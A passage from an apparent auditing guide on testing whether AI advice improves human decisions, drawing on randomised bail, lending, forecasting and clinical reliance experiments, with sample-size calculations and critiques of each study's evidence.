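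- **Randomising officers.** One officer's decisions resemble each other, so each additional case from her adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases per officer and r is the share of the variance that lies between officers. With 300 cases each and r at 1%, the trial needs four times as many cases, or about 200 officers per arm.

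Running the trial for longer cannot make up for a shortage of officers. At the same r, the trial would need at least 149 officers per arm, however many applications each one decided. The auditor can lower that number by adjusting for each officer's pre-trial results.

A holdout of this kind is not feasible for rare decisions, because a company that hires 100 people a year would take almost 300 years to make the required 29,800 hires. If its results varied as much as the loan scores, a one-year trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 35 points or more, so the company would learn almost nothing from finding no effect. Its auditor would learn more from short experiments, direct tests of the advice and forecasts recorded in advance.

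### When the tool changes during the trial

A vendor may well replace the tool within seven months. If all officers who receive the advice switch to the new version at once, the comparison between the arms remains fair, but the result averages over two tools. Paskov and colleagues warn that if officers switch at different times, people in the same arm receive different treatments. The bank should therefore ask the vendor to keep one version available until the trial ends. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), an evaluation of a medical AI system, recommends treating any substantive change to the model, its prompts or its data as a new version that needs rechecking before use.

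Testing a new version of a tool does not always require a whole new trial. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose reusing old results for patients on whom both versions agree, and recruiting new patients mainly where they disagree. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut the number of new patients by 46.6%. The method assumes that doctors respond to a recommendation the same way whichever version produced it, which may be false if they trust one version more.

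Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, allow for such differences in trust. They run the new version on the old trial's cases and calculate a range for the results it would have produced. Their central assumption, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one would have in the same case. The average outcome under the old version is therefore a minimum for the new one in cases that only the new version gets right, and a maximum in cases that only the old version got right.

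They assume that when the versions agree on a case, people rely more on the version with the better record on that kind of case. Its correct predictions then help at least as much as the other version's, and its wrong ones do at least as much harm. Where the old trial sets no limit, they use the best or worst possible outcome.

In a test of the method on simulated decisions based on the Dane County data, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the old model raised alerts on 28.1% of people and a retrained one on 45.6%. The calculated range for the retrained model was 0.616 to 0.737, which contained the true value of 0.728 and was a third as wide as the range from an earlier method. A range 0.12 wide could reveal a disastrous update, but not whether a gain of 0.02 had survived retraining.

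The method works best when the true answer is known for everyone in the trial, as when later tests settle a diagnosis. Lenders do not know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. When Zhang and colleagues hid the answers for the corresponding cases in one simulation, the range widened from 14 to 20 points. It still contained the true value, but the missing answers violated the method's assumptions, so the range could be misleading with other data.

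A bank can prepare for an update by logging the new version's recommendations without showing them to officers, who still use the old one. If the two versions differ on 1% of applications, the trial's result probably still applies, provided officers trust both about equally. If the versions differ on 30%, the bank needs new evidence on those applications.

### Whether it is fair to withhold advice

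Critics may object that a holdout is unfair. Two applicants with identical files can get different decisions because a computer assigned them to different groups, and the harm of a wrong refusal falls on the applicant.

The main reply is that nobody yet knows whether the advice helps. Applicants in the holdout get the bank's existing procedure, and the advice may turn out to make decisions worse. This reply fails if strong evidence already supports the tool, and it stops applying once the trial produces a clear result, so the bank should commit in advance to acting on that result.

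An organisation often cannot give a new tool to everyone at once, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes firms that allocated a limited number of AI licences at random among workers who had joined the experiment. Alibaba's trial of its AI agent lasted 17 days, and the company extended the agent to all its workers the next day. A staged rollout shortens the wait for workers without the tool, but once everyone has it, the organisation has no comparison group for measuring habituation.

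The bank can also limit the holdout to borderline applications, such as those in the score band that officers review. It then treats clearly strong and clearly weak applicants as before, and the trial covers the cases where advice is most likely to change the decision, though its result applies only to those cases. Putting only 10% of applications in the holdout also withholds advice from fewer people. Detecting the 2-point effect would then take about 8,100 applications without advice instead of 14,900, but about 81,000 in total instead of 29,800.

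Whether a holdout is lawful is a separate question that depends on the country and the type of decision, so a bank should get legal advice before it starts. If a law or regulator requires officers to consult a particular tool, the bank cannot withhold it, but it may still be able to randomise how or when the advice appears, for example by having some officers record their own view first.

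## What randomised trials in courts and lenders found

For two and a half years, Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld a risk score from a random half of its bail hearings. Researchers have analysed the trial several times, and their results show how hard it is to distinguish useless advice from advice that helps a little.

### Bail hearings in Dane County

Soon after an arrest in the county, a court commissioner decides whether the person can go free on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must first deposit cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags people at high risk of violent crime. It uses age and eight facts about charges and criminal history, but not race or gender. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Randomisation ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

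Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Commissioners agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Counting a new arrest as the bad outcome, the researchers found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total error when both kinds of error were weighted equally (a loss ratio of 1). The same was true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants analysed separately. They also found no good evidence that commissioners chose the right recommendations to override.

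A trial of this size could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the report never moved a commissioner's decision away from its recommendation, it changed 5.6% of decisions. Total error could then have fallen by at most 5.6 percentage points, and only if the tool was right every time it changed a decision. If it was right in 60% of those cases, the gain was 5.6 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.1 points. The margin of error for agreement is about 4 points, and the margin for total error is probably at least as large.

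The results were clearer when Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with the tool alone. When the two disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. Following it in every case would have led to significantly more unnecessary cash bail, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The commissioners did better than the tool at loss ratios of 1.78 and above, and the data did not show the tool to be better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the same facts, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail in every group of defendants.

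The best simple rule for deciding when commissioners should see the report was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores on both scales and a flag for violence. Compared with never showing it, this rule would have reduced total error by only 1 point.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the report had moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, the share who got a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%, mostly because commissioners set more cash bail of $500 or less. But new criminal activity followed 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly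 either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations but are not certain of either. The scores may have separated risks poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also rarely change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail, and that the rest would act the same way after either.

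If the second explanation is right, the similar crime rates are weak evidence about the quality of the decisions. If the report changed 5.6% of decisions and 5% of the people affected respond to bail, the crime rate could move by only about 0.3 percentage points, unless the report was unusually accurate at identifying the people who respond. Better decisions would mainly reduce needless bail and jail. The unchanged number of days in jail is therefore stronger evidence against a benefit than the unchanged crime rate.

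Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, extended the analysis to repeat arrests. Of the 4,445 people in their data, 968 had at least two cases and 315 had at least three. Jiang and colleagues estimated that always showing the report would lead to more new crimes in total than never showing it. This is weak evidence of harm, because it was the only statistically significant result among 24 estimated effects on misconduct, and 24 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about one such result by chance.

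Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the report, so it could have changed what they argued, and a defendant could have heard about it from her lawyer. That weakens the assumption that the advice affects behaviour only through the decision. Another objection, from Raji and Liu, is that people who see scores in half their cases may respond differently from people who always see them.

The county ended randomisation four years before the final results. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that all eligible defendants in custody would get a report from January 2020. This left the county without a holdout group for checking the tool later.

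### The same scores in Utah

The Utah trial that Imai and colleagues analysed used the same scores but a local formula for the recommendation. It covered 9,855 first arrests in four counties. It randomised defendants, so a person arrested again stayed in the same arm. Utah judges were far stricter than the tool, as the shares of all cases show.

| Recommendation and decision | Without the report | With the report |
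|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release, judge releases | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Tool recommends release, judge sets cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Tool recommends against release, judge releases | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Tool recommends against release, judge sets cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Agreement rose by 6 points, about as much as in Dane County, but here the report mostly made judges more lenient. Among people the tool recommended releasing, judges released 20% when they could not see the recommendation and 28% when they could.

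Imai and colleagues also report the share of each group that was arrested again within two years. An auditor can use those figures in the formula from the loan example to make a rough calculation.

| Per 100 cases | Without the report | With the report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then rearrested | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| Released, not rearrested | 16.1 | 20.6 | +4.5 |
| Cash bail | 81.7 | 76.4 | −5.3 |

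If an unnecessary cash bail counts as much as a release that ends in a new arrest (a loss ratio of 1), the report reduces total error by more than 3 points, about twice the margin of error. The break-even ratio is just under 0.2, and the data clearly favour using the report at ratios above about 0.35. About 84 of every 100 additional releases did not end in a new arrest. The overall rearrest rate was about 16% without the report and 17% with it, a difference within the range of chance.

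In the fuller analysis by Imai and colleagues, which also counts outcomes after cash bail, the case for the report grew stronger as the penalty assigned to cash bail increased. Giving a little weight to regret over unnecessary bail also tended to favour the report, but the effect faded at higher weights because the same calculation penalised releases where bail would have prevented a crime.

The trial's main weakness is that its results may not apply to people with certain out-of-state records, because the state's software could not produce a report for them. The simple calculation also leaves out any harm from cash bail when it is the correct decision.

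### Loan evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in lending that compared loan decisions made by human evaluators alone, by an algorithm alone, and by the two together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those made by either alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

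In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the experiment varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Those who could see them were better at choosing when to disagree, though they did not disagree much more often. The article's introduction describes the experiment differently, as evidence that loan officers decide better when someone encourages them to question AI.

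The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a few cases in which its reasons looked inconsistent. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant but list a long record of repaying on time as a main factor. Evaluators who noticed such contradictions were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, so a bank cannot judge its officers by how often they override a tool.

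Lu said that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Selective labels make such a claim difficult to support. Before relying on it, an auditor should check how the researchers established that the refused applicants would have repaid.

Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2*, studied the same two factors in a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. Lu and Zhang think it made evaluators reconsider cases and notice patterns they had overlooked. They suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people look for its mistakes in cases without a clear pattern, which is nearly the opposite of sending only the middle band of scores to an officer.

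Both experiments support showing reasons along with recommendations. But they share two authors and a similar design, so an auditor should not treat them as independent confirmation of each other. They also do not show that every explanation will help, since a persuasive explanation for a wrong recommendation could increase over-reliance.

### Trials that answer a different question

The largest reported gain in lending comes from *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), a randomised experiment that compared automated with human underwriting of car loans. It did not test advice to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

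These figures compare the AI alone with the human alone, so they don't show how much a bank would gain by giving its loan officers a scoring tool. Officers who see a score might achieve most of the AI's gain or none of it. Profits and default rates also don't measure the harm to creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses.

The difference was larger near underwriting thresholds where employees' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. An employee who gains from approving more loans may stretch a rule to get an application through. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the algorithm helped partly by limiting such conflicts and partly by handling complexity better. If conflicts of interest are the main problem, advice may achieve little, because the employee can ignore it.

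*Second Opinions* examines whether a person adds anything to an algorithm. The American lender LendingClub randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which gives a human reviewer a chance to revise the algorithm's decision. Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewers' changes also helped to predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's prediction, which suggests that the reviewers had noticed real risks.

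A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, so a reviewer could seem to predict defaults that she helped to cause. *Second Opinions* attributes the result to better screening instead. Because the study compares AI with human review to AI alone, it cannot show whether people decide better with AI advice than without it.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank to study how bank customers respond to advice. The bank was considering a new product, investments in personal loans. A machine learning model produced investment advice, and bankers revised it and had the final say. The bankers changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall.

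The researchers then approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first set of choices, received advice and made a final set. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI, advice from a banker working with the AI, or advice from a banker working with the AI that was labelled "human advice".

Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially on risky investments, and earned more as a result. The label made no significant difference, so customers do not seem to have believed that combining a banker with an AI produced better advice. A further online experiment suggested that a human's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice.

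The random comparison shows what makes people follow advice. It cannot show what AI advice adds, because every customer received advice that an AI had helped to produce. People who follow good advice more closely because a banker delivered it would presumably do the same with bad advice, so an auditor should be wary of a vendor that offers high acceptance of its recommendations as proof of their quality.

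### Advice from a language model

A language model can give an argument as well as a score, which may make its errors harder to spot. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks beyond the AI's capabilities, using it reduced the quality of the consultants' judgements by 19 percentage points. The researchers attributed the drop to over-reliance.

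This trial does compare people with AI to people without it, but the 19-point drop applies only to tasks that the AI could not do well. To estimate the effect on a whole job, an auditor also needs to know how common those tasks are. If advice improved judgements by 5 points on all other tasks, it would do harm overall once the tasks the AI does badly made up more than about 21% of the job. The share of such tasks changes as models improve, so an auditor has to estimate it for the model in use.

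Users may also find it hard to recognise such a task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* found that language models tended to drop their caution about cause and effect when they gave practical advice, although it tested only one language and a limited set of subjects and models. A manager who asks how to repeat last year's rise in sales may get a confident plan without being warned that the cause of the rise is unknown.

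### Why advice helped in some places and not in others

The trials differ in what they compare, so their results do not form a single scale of how well AI advice works.

| Trial | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County bail | Human with AI against human alone | No significant change in errors |
| Utah bail | Human with AI against human alone | More releases; fewer errors unless the loss ratio is low |
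| Wang and colleagues, loans | Human with AI, human alone and AI alone | Human with AI did best |
| Lu and Zhang, microloans | Human with AI, with different information and explanations | Best with both rich information and explanations |
| Jansen and colleagues, car loans | AI alone against human alone | AI alone did better |
| *Second Opinions*, LendingClub | AI with human review against AI alone | Reviewers found risks the AI had missed |
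| Yang and colleagues, investments | AI advice against advice from a banker with AI | Customers followed the banker more |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consulting | Human with AI against human alone | Worse judgements outside the AI's range |

The two bail trials used the same scores, so the quality of the tool probably doesn't fully explain their different results. How people decided before they had the advice is a more likely explanation. Utah judges set cash bail in 82% of cases without the report, and many of those defendants would not have been rearrested after release, so advice that pushed judges towards release could prevent many false positives. Dane County's commissioners were already more lenient than the tool, so they had less to gain from agreeing with it more often. The Utah trial was also five times the size of the interim Dane County sample, which made an improvement easier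 to detect.

How much a tool can improve outcomes also depends on the task. A lender cannot lose money on a loan it refuses, so every changed decision can affect its results. If Danser and colleagues are right about deterrence, most changes in bail decisions have no effect on crime, so even a very accurate tool would barely reduce it.

An accurate tool can fail to improve decisions because of how people use it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' readings on average, although extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, so they found agreement between the two more reassuring than they should have. Agarwal and colleagues concluded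 that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about combining the two. Their evaluators and the radiologists did different work with different tools, so explanations alone may not account for the difference. The comparison within the lending experiment is better evidence that how people use a tool can determine whether they benefit from it, because the task and the algorithm stayed the same while the display of reasons varied.

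Incentives and working conditions may also matter. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used soft information (facts that are hard to record as data, such as an owner's reputation). They added less when they had conflicts of interest, distrusted algorithms or were mentally tired.

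That study was not a randomised trial, and it had to estimate what the lender would have earned by following the AI. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a discussant's slide deck, criticises this estimate, mainly because it assumes the same risk of default even where the AI and the officer would have set a different loan size, term or interest rate. A lender could get firmer evidence by randomising both which applications receive advice and the conditions under which officers use it, for example by showing the algorithm's reasons on half of the advised applications.

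## Short experiments with managers and professionals

A company that hires 100 people a year is too small for a useful holdout, but it can ask its recruiters to spend an afternoon judging cases whose answers the auditor already knows. The recruiters see the tool's advice on a random half of the cases. No real applicant is at risk, and the auditor has the results the same day.

### Choosing the cases and the errors

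Suitable cases can be hard to find. In lending, selective labels limit which old files an auditor can use. Dell'Acqua's hiring experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, avoided this problem by using job applications from an international survey that had tested everyone's mathematics. Recruiters had to pick the applicants who were good at mathematics, so the right answer was known even for those they rejected. However, mathematical ability is only part of what an employer wants from a software engineer.

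If the tool is a language model, the auditor should use recent cases or remove names and dates, because the model may have learned the outcomes of older cases in training.

The auditor also controls how often the advice is wrong. A tool that errs on 5% of cases would make only two errors in a set of 40, so the auditor can add more errors to see how people respond to them. Participants can also answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, which shows whose minds the advice changed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which collected answers in steps. Giving a first answer may make people reluctant to change it, so half the participants could skip the first answer to check for this.

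If people are right 72% of the time without advice, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 1,200 decisions per arm, by the formula used for holdouts. Sixty people judging 40 cases each could supply enough decisions for two arms. A company with fewer recruiters can hire freelancers, as Dell'Acqua did, but it learns less about its own staff.

### Sorting reliance into four cells

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table divides all their judgements into four groups, by whether the AI's advice was right or wrong and whether the person followed or overrode it.

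| | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| Advice wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |

Participants followed 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 63.9% of judgements. If they had followed the AI every time, that figure would have been 75%.

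The overall agreement rate of 69.5% does not reflect any of this. Suppose a tool is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and three teams each follow its advice on 80 of the 100.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Team B | 70 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Team C | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

All three teams agree with the tool equally often, yet Team A makes no mistakes and Team C makes 40. In general, if the tool is right in a share *a* of cases and people agree with it in a share *g*, people's accuracy can be as high as 1 − |*a* − *g*|. When *a* and *g* add up to more than 1, it can be as low as *a* + *g* − 1.

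Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. To tell whether the advice caused the mistake, the auditor needs to know what the person answered before seeing the advice. These first answers also show how often the advice corrected a mistake.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) ran an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives, which they describe in *Research*, an article for Harvard Business Review. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) explains that each participant saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the shares in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone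 then gave a second forecast.

The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion group lowered its forecasts by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts were less accurate than its first, while the discussion group's had improved. The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence, and these became more common in the ChatGPT group and less common in the discussion group.

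The experiment had many participants, so it is good evidence that ChatGPT made forecasts more optimistic than discussion did. It is weak evidence about accuracy, because every forecast was for the same share in the same month. Suppose both groups started with an average forecast of $140. The ChatGPT group's average would then have risen to $145.11 and the discussion group's would have fallen to $137.80, so the ChatGPT group would have been closer on average if the final price was above about $141.46. Which group did better depended on that one price, however many executives took part. An auditor who wants to measure accuracy needs forecasts for many shares in several different months, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

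The experiment also had no group that revised its forecasts without help. It is therefore relevant to a firm that might replace meetings with a chatbot, but it does not show whether a chatbot would worsen the decisions of managers who already decide alone. Decimals are also an uncertain measure of confidence, because managers may copy them from the chatbot's answer. Asking managers for a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the price would test their confidence more directly.

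Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that ChatGPT extrapolated from Nvidia's past rise, that its detailed answers impressed people, and that colleagues restrained each other's extreme views. The experiment did not test these separately, but other research supports the first. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank the shares by their expected returns the following week. Over 1,283 such tests, it favoured shares that had recently done well. Returns in these data tended to reverse, so the shares it ranked highly tended to do worse.

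In a separate test on 500 samples, GPT-4o forecast an average monthly return of 2.0%, when the actual average was 1.12%. The ranges it gave with 80% confidence contained the actual return only 69% of the time. The most effective change to the prompt reduced the extrapolation by about 30%. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that models show such biases even though they can explain them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also extrapolated when forecasting the whole market. Newer models have replaced all three, so an auditor should repeat the test on the model that managers use.

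*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) comes closer to showing what AI adds to a discussion. It compared groups of sports fans who discussed their forecasts with and without AI agents. When the fans had to choose between two teams, the groups with agents were more accurate, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050). On over/under questions, which the fans knew less about, both kinds of group did worse than the betting odds implied. The researchers suggest that the agents may help only people who already know something about the subject.

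### How people change their minds

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) measured how far advice moves people's beliefs. In the experiment, 377 US residents looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They then received advice from an AI, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. Each participant completed up to 160 rounds, which produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

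People changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a firm belief, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm belief. Under standard probability theory, an undecided person should move more than someone who firmly believes the opposite. Suppose someone trusts a tool to be right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Its advice should move her from 50% to 80% if she was undecided, but only from 5% to 17% if she was almost sure of the opposite. Participants' beliefs shifted in the same way whether or not they knew how accurate the AI was.

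A large move away from a firm belief helps if the belief was wrong and does harm if it was right. An auditor should therefore include cases in which the advice contradicts answers that experienced staff usually get right. If many of these staff switch to the tool's answer, the tool can cause confident people to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 people, in which access to AI advice almost eliminated the answer "I don't know". The researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong, so people gained confidence but not knowledge. It is unknown whether the effect is as strong when advice is usually right. A loan officer who stops saying "I don't know" may also stop asking for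 missing documents, so an auditor should let participants in an experiment postpone a decision or ask for more information.

Apparent agreement between sources can lead people to follow AI advice more often even when it is no more accurate. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two separate assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. Participants followed the AI's overall advice more often when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had set it to be right 75% of the time in both cases. Disagreement did not make participants more likely to catch errors. Written explanations did improve decisions, so these findings do not justify hiding all of a tool's reasoning.

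### Recruiters who received better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua's experiment tested whether a better tool makes people less careful. It used prediction algorithms instead of chatbots, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but the concern remains. In the underlying model, a recruiter checks an application only when the tool leaves her in enough doubt to justify the effort. Suppose she checks whenever the chance that a candidate is good lies between 10% and 90%. If a more accurate tool puts that chance at 93% instead of 85%, she stops checking and accepts a 7% risk of error that checking could have removed.

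In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters were assigned one of three tools or none, and those with a tool were told how accurate it was. Each judged 44 applications. The first four came without advice and the next eight were for practice, so the main results cover the last 32. These results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| Tool | Tool correct | Advice followed | Recruiters correct | Seconds per application |
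|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua concluded that they also judged more accurately, but the evidence for this is thin. When judgments were scored only as right or wrong, the difference in accuracy was about 1 percentage point and could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was at or near statistical significance only when the score also counted how confident the recruiters were (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

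The recruiters with the stronger tool were also right 11 points less often than the tool itself, so following every recommendation would have helped them. Over-reliance may have caused some of their errors, but rejecting good advice caused more. The experiment is not a good reason to buy a worse tool. A company could record how long staff spend on each case and check whether that time falls when they get a better version.

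### Clinicians whose tool withheld its predictions

One possible remedy for over-reliance is a tool that withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For roughly half of the clinicians, the tool replaced its unreliable predictions with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

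The results below cover only conditions for which the tool's predictions were likely to do harm.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |

In the two error rows, unnecessary treatments are a share of patients without the condition, and missed treatments are a share of patients with it. Withholding the predictions removed almost all the additional unnecessary treatments but none of the additional missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was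 too small to establish that experience caused the difference.

A real tool would probably be worse at selecting which predictions to withhold. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to identify and withhold every wrong prediction, and they also withheld a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. The clinicians always treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the comparison.

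The result also matters for holdouts, because an officer who sees a blank space where the score usually appears may wonder why the tool gave no score. A bank should tell its officers that a computer hides scores at random, and it can run a short experiment to test whether they believe this.

### What many experiments show together

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine the results of hundreds of experiments on generative AI and compare them with their 2024 synthesis. The effects below are in standard deviations, which let researchers combine different measures of performance. Positive numbers mean people working with AI did better.

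| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 1,955 results from 420 papers, all with generative AI |
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

An effect of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, if performance follows a normal distribution. Advice can improve people's decisions even when the numbers are negative. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the 2024 synthesis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. People improved by 14 percentage points with the advice but were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

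The results behind the 2024 average also differed widely between tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions but better on creating content. Similarly, in the trial with Boston Consulting Group's consultants, those with the chatbot did 40% better on a creative product task, as Fortune (2023) reported, but worse on a business problem. Evidence that AI helps managers write is therefore weak evidence that it helps them make decisions.

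The 2026 comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone uses only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which probably leaves out most experiments with the newest models. Results varied so much between experiments that one cannot use the average to predict how a particular bank's officers will respond to its tool.

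### From the experiment to the job

The error rate in an experiment is usually artificial, so the auditor has to weight the effects of right and wrong advice by how often the tool gives each in the workplace. This adjustment is approximate, because people who see many errors may become more suspicious of all the advice.

The participants and incentives may also differ from those in real organisations. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Dell'Acqua used professionals, but the most they could earn for accuracy was a $20 bonus. Higher stakes might make them check more carefully. Accountability could make them check less carefully, since an officer may have to explain a wrong override but can blame the tool if she follows its bad advice. An auditor can test this by telling a random half of the participants that their manager will review their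 overrides.

An experiment can imitate the time pressure of normal work. If officers usually spend ten minutes on a file between telephone calls, they will probably check advice more carefully in a quiet room with no deadline than they do at work. An experiment that lasts one afternoon also cannot show how their reliance changes over months of use. The auditor can compare the results with the live log. If officers follow the tool on 70% of the test cases but on 95% of similar files at work, the experiment has probably understated their reliance.

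## Estimating the effect from existing records

Most audits begin after every officer has the tool, so the auditor has no holdout and has to find a comparison in the logs. Some branches may have received the tool later than others, the advice may change at a particular score, officers may differ in strictness, or officers may have decided some applications without looking at the advice. Each comparison relies on an assumption that random assignment would have guaranteed, and the auditor should test that assumption before trusting the result.

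### Branches that received the tool at different times

When a bank installs a tool branch by branch, the auditor can compare the change in results at branches that have just received it with the change over the same months at branches still waiting for it. This assumes that without the tool, results in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The assumption fails if, for example, the bank started with branches that were already improving. The auditor can check it by comparing how results changed in the two groups in the months before installation, when the changes should have been similar.

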